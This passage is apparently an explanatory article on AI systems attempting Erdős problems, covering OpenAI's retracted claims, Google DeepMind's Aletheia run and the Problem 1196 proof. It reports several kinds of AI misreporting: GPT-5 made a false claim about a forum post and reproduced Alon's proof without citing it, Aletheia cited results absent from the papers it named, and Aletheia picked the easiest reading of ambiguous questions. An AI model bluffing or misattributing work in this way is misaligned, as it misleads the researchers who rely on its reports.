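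ChatGPT may have learned a solution to the contest problem in training, or it may have found the identity itself. The difference matters little as evidence, because AI systems had already reached gold-medal level at the olympiad in 2025, and solving a selection problem for the same contest would have been unsurprising.

### Retrieving, deducing and re-deriving

GPT-5 retrieved the solution to Problem 339 and cited it. This was evidence that it could search and read mathematics, but not that it could prove the theorem. The reading was sometimes difficult, as with the 1984 paper on subharmonic functions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Howlett it was a mistake to call these models "just a search engine". Once or twice, he said, a model had pointed him to a result that let him prove something he was stuck on.

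Sometimes a system has to add a short argument to what it finds. A version of Problem 750 asks for a network that needs infinitely many colours if joined points must have different colours, but in which any m points include almost m/2 with no lines between them. A 1982 paper constructs such a network, in which almost all of any m points split into two groups with no lines inside either group. GPT-5 found the paper and deduced that the larger group is the set Erdős wanted. Bubeck and colleagues call this deduction easy, and it adds little to the 1982 theorem, but it does show that the model could apply a result about something slightly different.

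It is harder to say when a deduction stops being easy, because many arguments look obvious once someone has pointed to the right theorem, including some that nobody had thought of for decades. Liu treats Problem 728, which Barreto and Price solved with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026, as a problem that had been open, though minor and within reach of known methods. A stricter judge could call some such solutions rediscoveries, so any count of "new" results depends partly on the judge's standard.

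A system can also prove a known theorem without looking it up. Bubeck tested this in August 2025 with a paper on gradient descent, a method of minimising a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. The paper is about how large the steps can be while keeping each drop in the function's value no bigger than the one before. Its first version proved that steps up to 1/L always meet this condition, where L is the maximum rate at which the slope can change, and that steps above 1.75/L sometimes do not. A second version proved that all steps up to 1.75/L meet it.

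Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro only the first version and asked for an improvement. In under 18 minutes it proved that steps up to 1.5/L are safe. The theorem added nothing to mathematics, because a better one was already public, but it was much stronger evidence of ability than the ten Erdős solutions. Bubeck found no web searches when he checked the model's reasoning, and its proof was quite different from the one in the second version. He estimated that most experts would have needed a few days. But he worked for the company that made the model, and this was a single experiment.

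Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan studied networks on n points that satisfy a list of parity checks, each requiring the network to contain an even number of lines from some chosen set. They asked GPT-5 how many checks are needed to rule out every clique, meaning a network made up of all the lines within some group of points and no others. GPT-5 first produced a series of faulty arguments that the answer was about n, and a false claim that one of the two had asked the question on a public forum. After they challenged it, it produced an elegant and correct proof that at least n/2 checks, rounded down, are necessary. The two researchers then found a construction showing that this many checks are enough.

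They were excited that GPT-5 had given an exact answer to a question that had interested them for years. They soon learned that Noga Alon had published the same answer, with exactly the same proof, almost three years earlier. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced his proof without naming the source. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro about the problem afresh, it found Alon's paper.

Comparing an AI-generated proof with the earlier published one can help show whether the model copied it. An identical proof suggests copying, particularly if the argument is unusual. A different proof is better evidence of independent work, though the model could have reworked an argument from its training data.

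### The worth of a lost result

Finding a published solution may be weak evidence that an AI can prove theorems, but it can be useful to mathematicians. It saves them from spending months on questions that have already been answered, and it makes Bloom's list a better guide to what is still unknown. According to Howlett, by February 2026 AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved, mostly through literature search. The Decoder reports that Terence Tao saw literature review as one of AI's most immediate uses in mathematics.

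An old result can also lead to a new one. Nikita Zhivotovskiy and his coauthors had proved, for a problem in statistics, that a small number of points can approximate any convex set of a certain kind. When he gave GPT-5 the unpublished theorem and asked for related work, it found work by computer scientists on nearly the same approximations in problems with several competing goals. Because of this connection, he and his coauthors extended their theorem and improved a classical bound from that field in the convex case. The related work would have been hard to find with a search engine because the two fields used different words for the idea.

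After the October episode, Bloom, Tao and others also began posting failed searches on the site. Sawhney and Sellke call such a post a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in the literature. The certificate is soft because a search can miss a paper, as when GPT-5 missed Alon's paper in one conversation and GPT-5 Pro found it in another. First Proof's organisers ran similar checks but missed a partial proof of Martin Hairer's problem in an archived copy of his own website.

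### What people revised after the correction

OpenAI's staff withdrew the claim that the ten problems had been unsolved, and with it the suggestion that GPT-5 had proved ten new theorems. The references GPT-5 had found were correct and did not need to be withdrawn. Even in his rebuke, Bloom praised GPT-5 as a search tool, saying its ability was "useful and impressive enough" without being exaggerated.

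In the Erdős searches, GPT-5 supplied references to other people's papers, and Weil presented the solutions as new. Some critics were too harsh on the model. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that it had "simply scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own". That would be a fair description of what happened to Guruswami and Gopalan, but not of the Erdős searches.

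Not everyone saw or remembered the warning about the word "open". Barreto announced his solution to Problem 333 only two months later. Quanta Magazine reports that when he admitted the mistake, he said he had now "fallen for this twice" and asked the site's members to search the literature more carefully.

Commentators in October argued almost entirely about novelty and said little about whether these particular problems mattered. Nusca described Erdős problems as "notoriously challenging" in the same article that reported Bloom's correction. Marcus, who was scathing about the claim, agreed that solving a whole bunch of unsolved ones would be "a big deal". Yet Sawhney had looked up Problem 339 because it seemed too easy to be open. Ten new proofs would have been better evidence about GPT-5, but their significance would still have depended on which problems they solved. Sutherland thinks most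 Erdős problems are individual questions whose solutions need not have broader implications, and Howlett adds that a solution to one of the more obscure ones is rarely worth submitting to a journal.

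## Google DeepMind's run through 700 open Erdős problems

In December 2025, two months after OpenAI's claim about ten Erdős problems, Google DeepMind tried every problem that Bloom's site still listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports all 700 attempts, including the failures. The system correctly answered the intended question for 13 problems. Nine of those answers were already in the literature, and the four that seemed new were minor.

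### How Aletheia produced its answers

The team used Aletheia, the Gemini-based system that later attempted First Proof's questions. Its separate components draft, check and revise a solution until it passes the check or the system reaches a preset limit.

The team explains why it used a separate checker in a companion paper from February, *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026). A model often missed a flaw while writing a proof but recognised it when given the finished answer without the reasoning behind it. The team suggests that training may encourage models to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

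Aletheia could also search the web. Training the model to use search made invented references much rarer, but it still misquoted real papers. In one example, it credited a "classical result" to a 1976 paper by Galambos, but the team could not find the result there.

The checker approved answers to 212 of the 700 problems. The team needed the checker because it had too few experts to read an answer to every problem. Lean would have checked correctness more reliably, but mathematicians have translated only a tiny part of the research literature into it, so a system confined to Lean could not have used most published theorems.

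### How mathematicians graded the answers

Most of the mathematicians who read the 212 answers first were not specialists in the relevant areas. They worked quickly, at the risk of some misjudgements, and had cut the list to 27 candidates by about 21 December. Specialists then examined the 27 carefully, and consulted outside experts when a proof was correct but might not be new. The 212 answers ended up in five groups:

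| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 |
| Correct only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct, but a solution was already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |
| Too ambiguous to mark | 12 |

Of the 200 answers the team could grade, 63 (31.5%) were technically correct, but only 13 (6.5%) answered the question Erdős had meant. All 200 had passed Aletheia's checker, so passing it was weak evidence even that an answer was technically correct.

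The human graders did not always agree either. Four of the five mathematicians who read Aletheia's original answer to Problem 1051 accepted it, but the fifth rejected it because an important step relied on unspecified "standard comparison theorems". They could not settle the disagreement, so the paper uses a proof from another run. Barreto, who announced the mistaken claim about Problem 333 and later became an author of the paper, has since formalised the solution in Lean.

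### Correct answers to the wrong question

The 50 answers to unintended readings are misformalizations, and many were trivial. In some cases the website or Erdős himself had left out a condition. More often Aletheia picked the wrong meaning of a technical term, because nobody had given it the definitions on Bloom's site. When a question was ambiguous, it also tended to choose the reading that was easiest to answer, even if an expert could see at once that Erdős had not meant it.

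The mistake in Problem 75 was much harder to catch. The problem concerns an infinite network that needs ℵ₁ colours, the smallest uncountable number, if joined points must have different colours. Erdős asked whether such a network can exist if every large finite piece of it must contain a large set of points with no lines between them. Aletheia correctly deduced from a 2020 theorem by Chris Lambie-Hanson that it can. Outside experts then told the team that the intended problem also required the network to have only ℵ₁ points. Bloom had copied the statement accurately from a 1995 paper in which Erdős had forgotten this condition. The team left Problem 75 out of the 13. Lean would not have exposed the mistake, since the proof did establish the statement on the website.

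### Why the number of new solutions fell

Checking whether a correct solution was new, and whether it addressed the right question, took longer than any other stage. At one point the team thought nine of Aletheia's solutions were new. The paper's abstract gave five when it first appeared in January 2026, and four after a revision on 5 February. According to Feng and colleagues, these reductions all came from sorting out what was already in the literature, not from finding errors in the proofs.

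The change from five to four concerned Problem 935. The "powerful part" of a whole number is what remains after removing every prime that divides it only once, so the powerful part of 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5 is 72. Erdős multiplied n by at least the next two whole numbers and asked whether the powerful part of the product can exceed any chosen multiple of n². Aletheia used solutions of x² − 8y² = 1, which give consecutive numbers 8y² and x², such as 288 and 289. Both equal their own powerful parts, and with n = 8y², their product already exceeds n². Aletheia then showed that the next number can be divisible by the square of an arbitrarily large prime, so the answer is yes.

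After the paper came out, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that Problem 367 includes almost the same question as Problem 935. He had posted the same construction on Problem 367's page on 20 November, less than two weeks before the run began. The team moved Problem 935 from the new solutions to the rediscoveries, so the total stayed at 13. Google DeepMind (2026) gave the corrected figure of four new solutions when it announced the work on 11 February, but the companion paper still includes Problem 935 in one list of the new solutions.

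Aletheia probably found this construction independently. Its logs show that it never opened the page for Problem 367, and van Doorn wrote his comment after the model's training cutoff. Its solution to Problem 1089 is less likely to be independent. The logs never show Aletheia opening the 1981 paper with the answer, but they contain many mentions of that paper's sequel. Feng and colleagues think this was very likely "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without naming the source. The logs can't settle the question because they show which pages Aletheia opened during the run, not what the model learned in training.

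Neither solution gave mathematicians a new theorem, but the one for Problem 935 is better evidence of Aletheia's ability. For five other problems, Aletheia only found a published solution, as GPT-5 had done in October. One was Problem 333. The team already knew about Erdős's 1977 paper when Barreto announced his proof at Christmas, and a team member posted the correction.

### What the new solutions achieved

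Aletheia solved Problem 652 by applying a published theorem about how often points and curves can meet. It cited a result that the team could not find, and it gave the wrong exponents, but the argument worked once people had corrected them. Aletheia answered one part of Problem 1040 with a simple example, but its argument for the other part was wrong.

Problem 654 concerns n points in the plane, no four of them on a circle. Erdős asked whether at least one point must have almost n different distances to the others. Aletheia's counterexample puts half the points on the vertical axis, at heights of plus or minus a power of 3, and half on the horizontal axis, at plus or minus a power of 2. From any point on one axis, the points on the other form mirror-image pairs at equal distances, so those n/2 points give only n/4 distances. The points on its own axis give fewer than n/2, so the total is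 less than 3n/4. A circle through four of the points would cross each axis at two of them. By the intersecting chords theorem, some power of 3 would then equal a power of 2, which is impossible.

Erdős himself had called the conjecture on the website perhaps too optimistic, and Aletheia's example disproves it. In other papers he also required that no three points lie on a line, which rules out the example. Aletheia tried this version too and got it wrong, so the team counted the solution as partial.

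Problem 1051 was the most interesting of the four. It concerns increasing sequences of whole numbers a₁, a₂, a₃, … in which aₙ eventually stays above c^(2^n) for some c greater than one. Erdős and Graham asked whether the sum 1/(a₁a₂) + 1/(a₂a₃) + … must be irrational. Aletheia proved that it must.

Suppose the sum were a fraction with denominator q. Multiplying the part of the sum from the nth term onwards by q and by the product of the first n numbers would then give a positive whole number, because the product cancels the denominators of all the earlier terms. Aletheia showed that the numbers would also have to grow steadily, roughly like L^(2^n) for some L greater than one. The product of the first n numbers would be roughly L^(2 × 2^n), and the rest of the sum roughly L^(−3 × 2^n). Multiplying these together and by q would give a result that shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is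 a contradiction because a positive whole number is at least one.

The team found earlier work on closely related problems but no human argument that seemed to have directly inspired this solution. It tentatively called the result an early example of an AI system autonomously resolving a "slightly non-trivial" Erdős problem of mild wider interest. Its experts thought none of the four solutions would have made a research paper and some were at the level of student exercises.

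### A scale for autonomy and significance

To separate achievements by AI from advances in mathematics, the team proposed in the companion paper that people rate each result twice. The autonomy rating is H if people supplied the core mathematics, C if people and AI both contributed something essential, and A if AI supplied the core without essential human help. The significance rating runs from 0 to 4:

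| Level | Name | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Suitable for an olympiad or as an exercise for a doctoral student |
| 1 | Minor novelty | New, but not enough for a professional research paper |
| 2 | Publication grade | Publishable in a reputable research journal |
| 3 | Major advance | Published in one of the top five general mathematics journals |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | Of generational importance, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

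The team rated the solutions to Problems 652, 654 and 1040 as A0 and the solution to Problem 1051 as A1. People and AI later worked together to extend Problem 1051 into a research paper, which the team rated C2. Its highest rating for autonomous work was A2, for a calculation of eigenweights, constants that arise in arithmetic geometry. Aletheia did the calculation using techniques from algebraic combinatorics that were unfamiliar to the mathematicians who posed the question. The team rated none of its results at level 3 or 4.

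The scale makes it harder to present an A0 result as a breakthrough. It is less useful for comparing serious results, since level 2 covers the vast majority of professional papers, from very minor to extremely influential. The team made level 2 this wide to avoid disputes about human research, and warned the public not to take an A2 paper as a sign that AI had reached the level of human mathematicians.

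The levels also mix significance with difficulty and novelty. Erdős's coin-tossing proof would make a good student exercise, which is the standard for level 0, yet it changed how combinatorialists work. Level 3 depends on the judgement of journal editors, who may take more than a year to decide. The team stressed that only experts in the relevant field can rate significance, so the scale is only a way to report their opinions.

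*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes a related proposal for science in general. The proposal defines six levels of autonomy and treats the significance of discoveries and the reliability of the system separately.

### Obscurity, difficulty and failed attempts

Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia resolved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. They thought the right expert could easily have answered any of the four apparently new ones, except possibly Problem 1051. They also found it plausible that someone had solved these problems years ago but had not thought the answers worth publishing. In their experience, human mathematicians today very rarely announce a result that is already in print. They suspected this happened so often with AI and Erdős problems because the solutions were too simple to attract attention when people found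 them.

This conclusion applies only to the 13 problems that Aletheia could resolve in a week, which were probably among the easiest on the list. GPT-6 Astra's low success rate on FrontierMath Erdős suggests that some of the other 687 are hard, not merely obscure.

A problem's age is weak evidence of its difficulty, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a listed problem is equally likely to be easy, meaning that half of serious attempts succeed, or hard, meaning that only 2% do. If nobody seriously attempts it for 50 years, the chance that it is hard is still 50%.

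If five people have tried independently and failed, the estimate changes. An easy problem would remain unsolved after five attempts with probability 0.5^5, or about 3%, and a hard one with probability 0.98^5, or about 90%. The chance that the problem is hard is therefore 0.904 / (0.904 + 0.031), or about 97%. The calculation does not use the problem's age of 50 years, which is informative only because people have had more time to try an older problem.

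The earlier attempts also affect how impressive a solution is. Suppose an AI system has the same success rates as these people and solves the problem on its first attempt. The chance that the problem was hard is then only about 4% if nobody had tried it before, but about 54% if five people had failed.

Real attempts are harder to count because mathematicians rarely publish their failures. Five people who all try the same standard method also provide less evidence than five who try different ones. The "open" label means only that Bloom knows of no published solution, so it doesn't show how many real attempts there have been.

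### Banach space problems with a history

Some problems have a record of attempts. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) describes how two mathematicians used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on questions about Banach spaces, which are often infinite-dimensional spaces whose vectors have a length. First, a program collected unanswered questions from research papers, and AI agents tried to settle them. These were often minor questions that the papers had left open, and known results might already have implied some of the answers. Many of the solutions that the model marked as complete passed checking, so the pair also gave it harder problems chosen by people.

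They present proofs for five of these. One problem asks whether a space called L_p(L_1) is "primary", meaning that whenever it splits into two suitable parts, at least one part has the same structure as the whole. Four specialists had proved this for the related space L_1(L_p) and named L_p(L_1) as one of the prominent cases still open. They later published a first step towards a proof for L_p(L_1). These partial results are much better evidence of difficulty than an "open" label, because they show that capable people tried and how far they got.

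The model's answer had the right overall structure but was not a complete proof. The two mathematicians had to reorganise it and work out arguments it had only indicated, and the finished version takes up about 50 pages. They judged the original output for the other four problems essentially correct. They considered several of the results substantial enough for separate papers, but they were assessing their own work, and one of the two mathematicians had proposed the L_p(L_1) problem.

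Acuaviva and Acuaviva found that checking proofs was one of their main bottlenecks. For another problem, about how far apart infinitely many unit vectors can be, the model produced two substantially different proofs. They included only one in the paper because they had not yet checked the other thoroughly enough. In the Erdős run, by contrast, searching the literature was harder than checking correctness, possibly because most of the solutions were short.

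### Counting the attempts behind a success

These five proofs were selected, so they do not show how often the model succeeds. The two mathematicians say their project should not serve as a general measure of AI reliability.

The Erdős run allows an estimate of Aletheia's success rate. Aletheia correctly answered the intended question for 13 of 700 problems, or 1.9%, and found apparently new answers, some of them partial, for four, or 0.6%. If Google DeepMind had announced only the proof for Problem 1051, readers could not have told whether Aletheia solves most problems of this kind or about one in 700. Even a system with a 0.5% chance of solving each problem would be expected to solve three or four of the 700. A theorem is weaker evidence of a system's ability if the system failed on many other problems, though the theorem's mathematical value is the same.

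The failures also took up time. On Tao's advice, the team prominently reported the figures for wrong and vacuous answers. It noted that people who say AI is accelerating mathematics often count only the cases where a model was faster than a person, and leave out the hours experts spend on faulty proofs, subtle errors and searches for possible plagiarism.

A success rate also depends on how people chose the problems. The team later gave the 13 problems on which Aletheia had succeeded to Gemini Deep Think, a system using the same underlying model. Deep Think solved eight of them with about twice the computing power. Aletheia had found published solutions to four of the five that Deep Think missed. This comparison favours Aletheia, because Deep Think might have solved some of the 687 problems where Aletheia had failed, but the team did not test it on them.

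The autonomy and significance ratings don't account for the number of attempts. Problem 1051 would be rated A1 whether Aletheia had tried one problem or 700. The eigenweights paper, rated A2, came from a wider test on research problems, and the system made no progress on most of them on its own. The team also proposed "interaction cards" that list the main prompts and responses behind a paper. These help readers judge how much people contributed, but a card for a successful paper does not record the problems the system failed to solve.

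## How the Erdős problems community classifies AI solutions

After the mistaken claims of October and Christmas 2025, people following AI work on Erdős problems had reason to wonder whether each new solution was already in print. Terence Tao set up a public wiki where he and other contributors record what AI systems have done on each problem. They sort the entries by how much humans helped and what the literature already contained, and they revise an entry when someone finds a relevant older paper.

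### The wiki's categories

The wiki has five main categories. One tally of its entries, with data to 30 June 2026, gives these totals:

| Category | Problems |
|---|---|
| AI alone, with no comparable earlier work found | 57 |
| AI solution, with relevant literature found afterwards | 24 |
| AI solution, with relevant literature known beforehand | 37 |
| People and AI working together | 116 |
| AI search that located existing literature | 77 |

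The first total is the least secure, because one comment pointing to an old paper can move a problem into the second category. Adding the five totals also doesn't give the number of problems solved by AI, because the wiki includes partial results and a successful literature search proves nothing new.

The categories separate autonomy from novelty but do not rate significance. A forgotten puzzle and a conjecture that specialists had worked on for decades each count as one problem. Tao and the other contributors warn readers about these differences. They also warn that "open" labels are provisional and that a formalization can misstate the original problem.

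Another warning is that people seldom report failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the wiki. Companies sometimes disclose how many problems they tried. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a second Google DeepMind team announced solutions to nine of 353 open problems (about 2.5%), at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. People had already translated these problems into formal logic.

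Hobbyists' attempts are harder to count. Barreto and Price gave GPT-5.2 batches of problems and found that it made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make a problem sound easier than it was. Price then gave each proposed solution to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until he had something that looked workable. He said that his solution to Problem 1196 took one prompt and about 80 minutes, while Problem 851 took more than 20 rounds and perhaps 15 to 20 hours.

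### Problem 728 and its faulty wording

Ten days after withdrawing their claim about Problem 333, Barreto and Price had a proof of Problem 728 from GPT-5.2 Pro. This time nobody found an earlier solution, but that is less impressive than it sounds because the problem had an odd history.

Erdős Problem #728 is whether a!b! can divide n!(a+b−n)! for infinitely many n when a+b exceeds n by more than any chosen multiple of log n. Here a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. If a equals n, the two expressions are identical and the answer is trivially yes, so a sensible version must keep both a and b well below n. According to *AI Solves Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a summary of a post by Tao, Erdős's original formulation was incorrect and people had only recently reconstructed a proper one.

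The proof takes n = 2m, a = m and b = m+k. The condition then requires C(m+k, k) to divide C(2m, m), where C(r, s) is the number of ways to choose s objects from r. This always holds for k = 1. For k = 2 it can fail, for example at m = 4, because 15 does not divide 70. The task is to find infinitely many m for which it holds with k as large as a chosen multiple of log m.

By a classical theorem of Kummer, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) is the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. If p is larger than 2k and p^t divides one of the numbers m+1, …, m+k, then each of the last t digits of m in base p is big enough to produce a carry, so p divides C(2m, m) at least t times. For the smaller primes, a counting argument shows that some values of m produce many carries in every such prime base at once, while none of m+1, …, m+k is divisible by an unusually high power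 of a small prime.

Barreto used Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, to check the proof formally. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and the most prolific commenter on Bloom's site, then had ChatGPT turn the formal version into a readable account. Tao was more interested in this last step than in the solution, and pointed to the new ability to "rapidly write and rewrite expositions of the solution".

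The claim that an AI system was the first to solve the problem held up, but the result came to look less original. Erdős and Carl Pomerance had used similar arguments to study the divisors of C(2m, m), so the method was close to existing work even though the theorem was new. The fact that the problem was open is also weaker evidence than usual that it was hard. Because of the faulty wording, the correct version was only months old, so people could hardly have spent decades failing to solve it.

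### Problem 281 and two old theorems

Later in January, Somani, who had worked on Problem 397, obtained a proof of Problem 281 from GPT-5.2 Pro. Tao called it perhaps the most unambiguous case so far of an AI system solving an open problem.

Suppose we have an infinite list of whole numbers n₁, n₂, n₃, …. For each nᵢ in turn, we choose a remainder and cross out every whole number that leaves that remainder when divided by nᵢ. Suppose also that the numbers left at the end have density zero whatever remainders we choose. Erdős asked whether, for any small fraction, some fixed number of steps is always enough to leave less than that fraction of the whole numbers. The difficulty is that the same number of steps has to work for every choice of remainders.

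A commenter then noticed that two known theorems together answer the question. The first, which Davenport and Erdős proved in 1936, implies that if every chosen remainder is zero, the density left after finitely many steps shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows. The second, due to Rogers, shows that for any finite list, setting every remainder to zero crosses out the least. Every other choice therefore leaves no more behind after the same number of steps, so the density it leaves also shrinks to zero.

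This moved Problem 281 from the wiki's first category to its second. It is a rediscovery under the definition used for the October cases, since the answer follows easily from published work, even though no earlier paper seems to have stated it. The problem's difficulty also needed reassessing, because someone who knew both theorems could have solved it in a few lines.

The earlier literature removed most of the theorem's novelty, but much of the evidence for GPT-5.2 Pro's ability remains. The model's argument came from ergodic theory and was, according to the wiki, "rather different" from the older approach. Copying is therefore a less likely explanation here than it was for Guruswami and Gopalan's problem, where GPT-5 gave exactly Alon's proof.

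### Problem 1196 and random chains

Tao had noticed that, in the solutions collected so far, when an AI system worked entirely alone, the proof was usually short and followed a standard technique, and in many cases someone found a very similar result in the literature. Problem 1196, which GPT-5.4 Pro solved in April 2026, did not fit this pattern.

The problem concerns primitive sets, in which no number divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Each member a has the weight 1/(a log a), and the set's total is the sum of these weights. Erdős proved in 1935 that the total never exceeds a fixed bound, however many numbers the set contains. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi later conjectured that if every member is at least x, the total is at most one plus an error that shrinks to zero as x grows. The one in this bound cannot be lowered, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors form a primitive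 set whose total approaches one as k increases.

Specialists had tried to prove this conjecture, which Tao's blog post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026) describes as one of the best-known open problems about primitive sets. Jared Lichtman of Stanford, building on earlier work, had lowered the bound to about 1.399. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that Price, who was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics, needed only one prompt. He gave the model only the problem statement, according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026).

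The new idea was a way to break a number down at random. Each step divides the current number n by one of its prime or prime-power divisors, chosen with probability log p / log n, where p is the prime involved. From 12, for example, the process divides by 2 or by 4 with probability 0.28 each, and by 3 with probability 0.44. The probabilities add up to one because the logarithms of a number's prime factors add up to the logarithm of the number. A process like this, in which each step depends only on the current number, is called a Markov chain. This one is named after the von Mangoldt function, which supplies the logarithms.

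Another version of the process runs upwards from 1 and produces an endless random chain of numbers, each dividing the next. A primitive set can contain at most one number from any such chain, so the probabilities that the chain passes through each of the set's members add up to at most one. For a large number a, the probability that the chain passes through a is almost exactly 1/(a log a), the weight in the conjecture. The total weight can therefore exceed one by at most a constant divided by log x.

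Earlier proofs had, in effect, used a different process that always removes the largest prime factor, so that 12 leads to 4, then 2, then 1. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) traces this process to Erdős's 1935 paper, although he did not describe it in those terms. It tends to leave numbers whose largest prime factor is smaller than usual, and its probabilities don't match the required weights, so the argument gives a bound of about 1.78 instead of one. The new process favours large primes but does not always remove the largest, and this eliminates the loss.

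Specialists valued both the theorem and this explanation of why the old methods had stalled. Lichtman, who had spent four years on a related conjecture of Erdős, said the proof belonged in "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs. A specialist commented on the problem's page on Bloom's site that he had long hoped to improve the bound by tracking more of the largest prime factors, but that this led to optimization problems with complicated multiple integrals. He was pleased to see the AI's argument cut the "Gordian knot".

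### What people built on the idea

Within three weeks, eight people had written a paper based on the method, including Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Tao and OpenAI's Boris Alexeev. They used the method to settle a second conjecture of Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi, Problem 1217. The conjecture is that a set with enough total weight must contain an infinite chain of numbers, each dividing the next, that is in a precise sense about as dense as the set.

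They also proved a corrected form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had long seen as a unifying statement for the subject. The theorem concerns primitive sets whose members all have at least k prime factors, drawn from a fixed list of odd primes. Among these sets, the set of all products of exactly k of the listed primes has the largest total. The method also gave a shorter proof of Lichtman's best-known theorem, that the primes have the largest total of any primitive set.

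Other people applied the idea to other problems. Przemek Chojecki used GPT-5.4 to solve Problem 858, about sets that avoid only certain kinds of divisibility. A comment on Bloom's page *Erdős Problem #858* calls that solution the cleanest application of the idea, but also the messy result of much back-and-forth with several copies of the model. Will Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky found versions for polynomials and for permutations. However, Alexeev and colleagues say that Problem 143 remains challenging with their techniques. It is a similar question about real numbers, where divisibility has no obvious counterpart.

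These later results, which appeared within weeks, are better evidence of significance than the age of the conjecture. But the people extending the method were also promoting it, so its use by mathematicians outside this group will be stronger evidence.

The paper also shows how coarse the wiki's categories are, since a single idea led to results with quite different divisions of labour between people and AI. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proofs for Problems 1196 and 1217 on its own. For the theorem about primes, people supplied the downward chain and suggested the key estimates, and the model helped with the rest. An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted with the Banks–Martin theorem.

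### Ten more attempts at Problem 1196

Opinions about Problem 1196 also changed, though not because of an old paper. On Bloom's page for the result, *Erdős Problem #1196*, one commenter at first thought the AI had been "lucky", because slightly different processes, such as removing one prime at a time, led to explicit formulas with awkward extra factors. Another commenter replied that the von Mangoldt process worked for a good structural reason, but still suspected some luck in finding it.

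The published summary of the model's reasoning did not settle where the idea came from. It showed the model trying random chains early on, dropping them, looking for counterexamples and then returning to the chains, but it never mentioned the von Mangoldt function. When people asked the model afterwards where the idea had come from, its answers did not identify the moment either, and a model's later account of its own reasoning is weak evidence in any case.

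A commenter then raised the problem of survivor bias. People were running thousands of copies of these models on Erdős problems and reporting almost only their successes, so one proof could be the product of many random attempts. The commenter suggested running the model again on Problem 1196 without internet access and promising in advance to report the results either way.

Arb Research shared ten further runs of GPT-5.4 Pro, which it had instructed not to search the internet. Eight runs produced a claimed proof after 37 to 67 minutes. The other two did not, and one of those stopped after two minutes. Almost all the runs used a random chain, but none used the von Mangoldt process. Some reached an even sharper inequality by a different method.

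These figures come from a commenter's quick reading, and the claimed proofs may contain errors. Even so, the figures make luck a poor explanation and are much stronger evidence of the model's ability on this problem than a single success would be. They also suggest that the problem was easier than its history implied. The commenter concluded that several natural approaches make it "actually quite tractable", and that earlier work had concentrated on a less suitable one.

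Both judgements can be right. Specialists did try and fail, but many of them started from the same approach, so their failures are stronger evidence that this approach was hard to improve than that the problem was hard.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish three ways to reproduce a result of this kind: rebuilding the formal proof, rerunning the process that produced it, and reconstructing the mathematical argument independently. For Problem 1196, the startup Math Inc. produced a version in Lean, Arb reran the model, and mathematicians reworked the proof in their own terms. Only the reruns changed the estimate of the problem's difficulty.

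### What a bare proof leaves out

Tao and the other contributors to the wiki also point out that an AI solution may answer the question without the comments a mathematician usually adds on where the idea came from, how it relates to earlier work, which approaches failed and what might be worth trying next. Two solutions to the same problem can therefore have the same status on Bloom's site but differ greatly in how useful they are to other mathematicians.

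One commenter noted that AI-generated proofs, including the first proof of Problem 1196, tend to cover routine steps at length and the most original ones only briefly. A reader could have checked every line of that proof without noticing that the choice of random process was the important step.

The later paper, by Alexeev and colleagues, supplied much of what was missing. It compared the new process with the old one and explained why the old one lost a factor. It also showed that the strategy was a natural one to try, because for any upper bound on the total weight of all primitive sets, there must be a random chain that proves it. The remaining problem is to find a chain simple enough to calculate with, and the von Mangoldt process turned out to be one.

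Some of the connections came from AI systems. Five of the paper's remarks came from suggestions by GPT, though the human authors discarded several other suggestions. One commenter used Gemini to compare Arb's proofs with earlier work on random prime factorizations. This comparison and the proofs led to a continuous version of the chain, the "zeta process", which commenters used to sketch new proofs of known theorems about how large numbers factorize. Tao thinks the process may lead to a theory of how a number's prime factors build up over time. So an AI system can supply comments and connections when asked, but experts still had to decide which were worth keeping.

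Nobody has worked out how GPT-5.4 Pro chose the von Mangoldt process or why it kept that idea while abandoning others. Later authors can explain why a method works, but they can't give a first-hand account of a search they didn't carry out.

Tao calls explaining a proof and placing it in context "proof digestion." For Problem 1196, this was still slow, even though finding and checking the proof had been fast. The conjecture was well known, and the world's leading specialist on it helped write the paper. Few problems are likely to receive this much attention. Problem 728 also got a readable account, but ChatGPT wrote it from the formal proof, and a readable account does not by itself show that anyone has thought about what the result is good for.

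Wouter van Doorn, who found the overlap between Problems 935 and 367, credits AI with most of the ideas in many of his recent papers. He then tries to understand, simplify and generalize those ideas, and says his final proofs are easier to read than ChatGPT's. But Bloom sees many submissions from people who ask an AI system to find a proof, check it and write it up, and then post a paper of 100 or 200 pages. He told Quanta Magazine that no human has read such a paper or is going to read it.

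## Two famous conjectures disproved with AI

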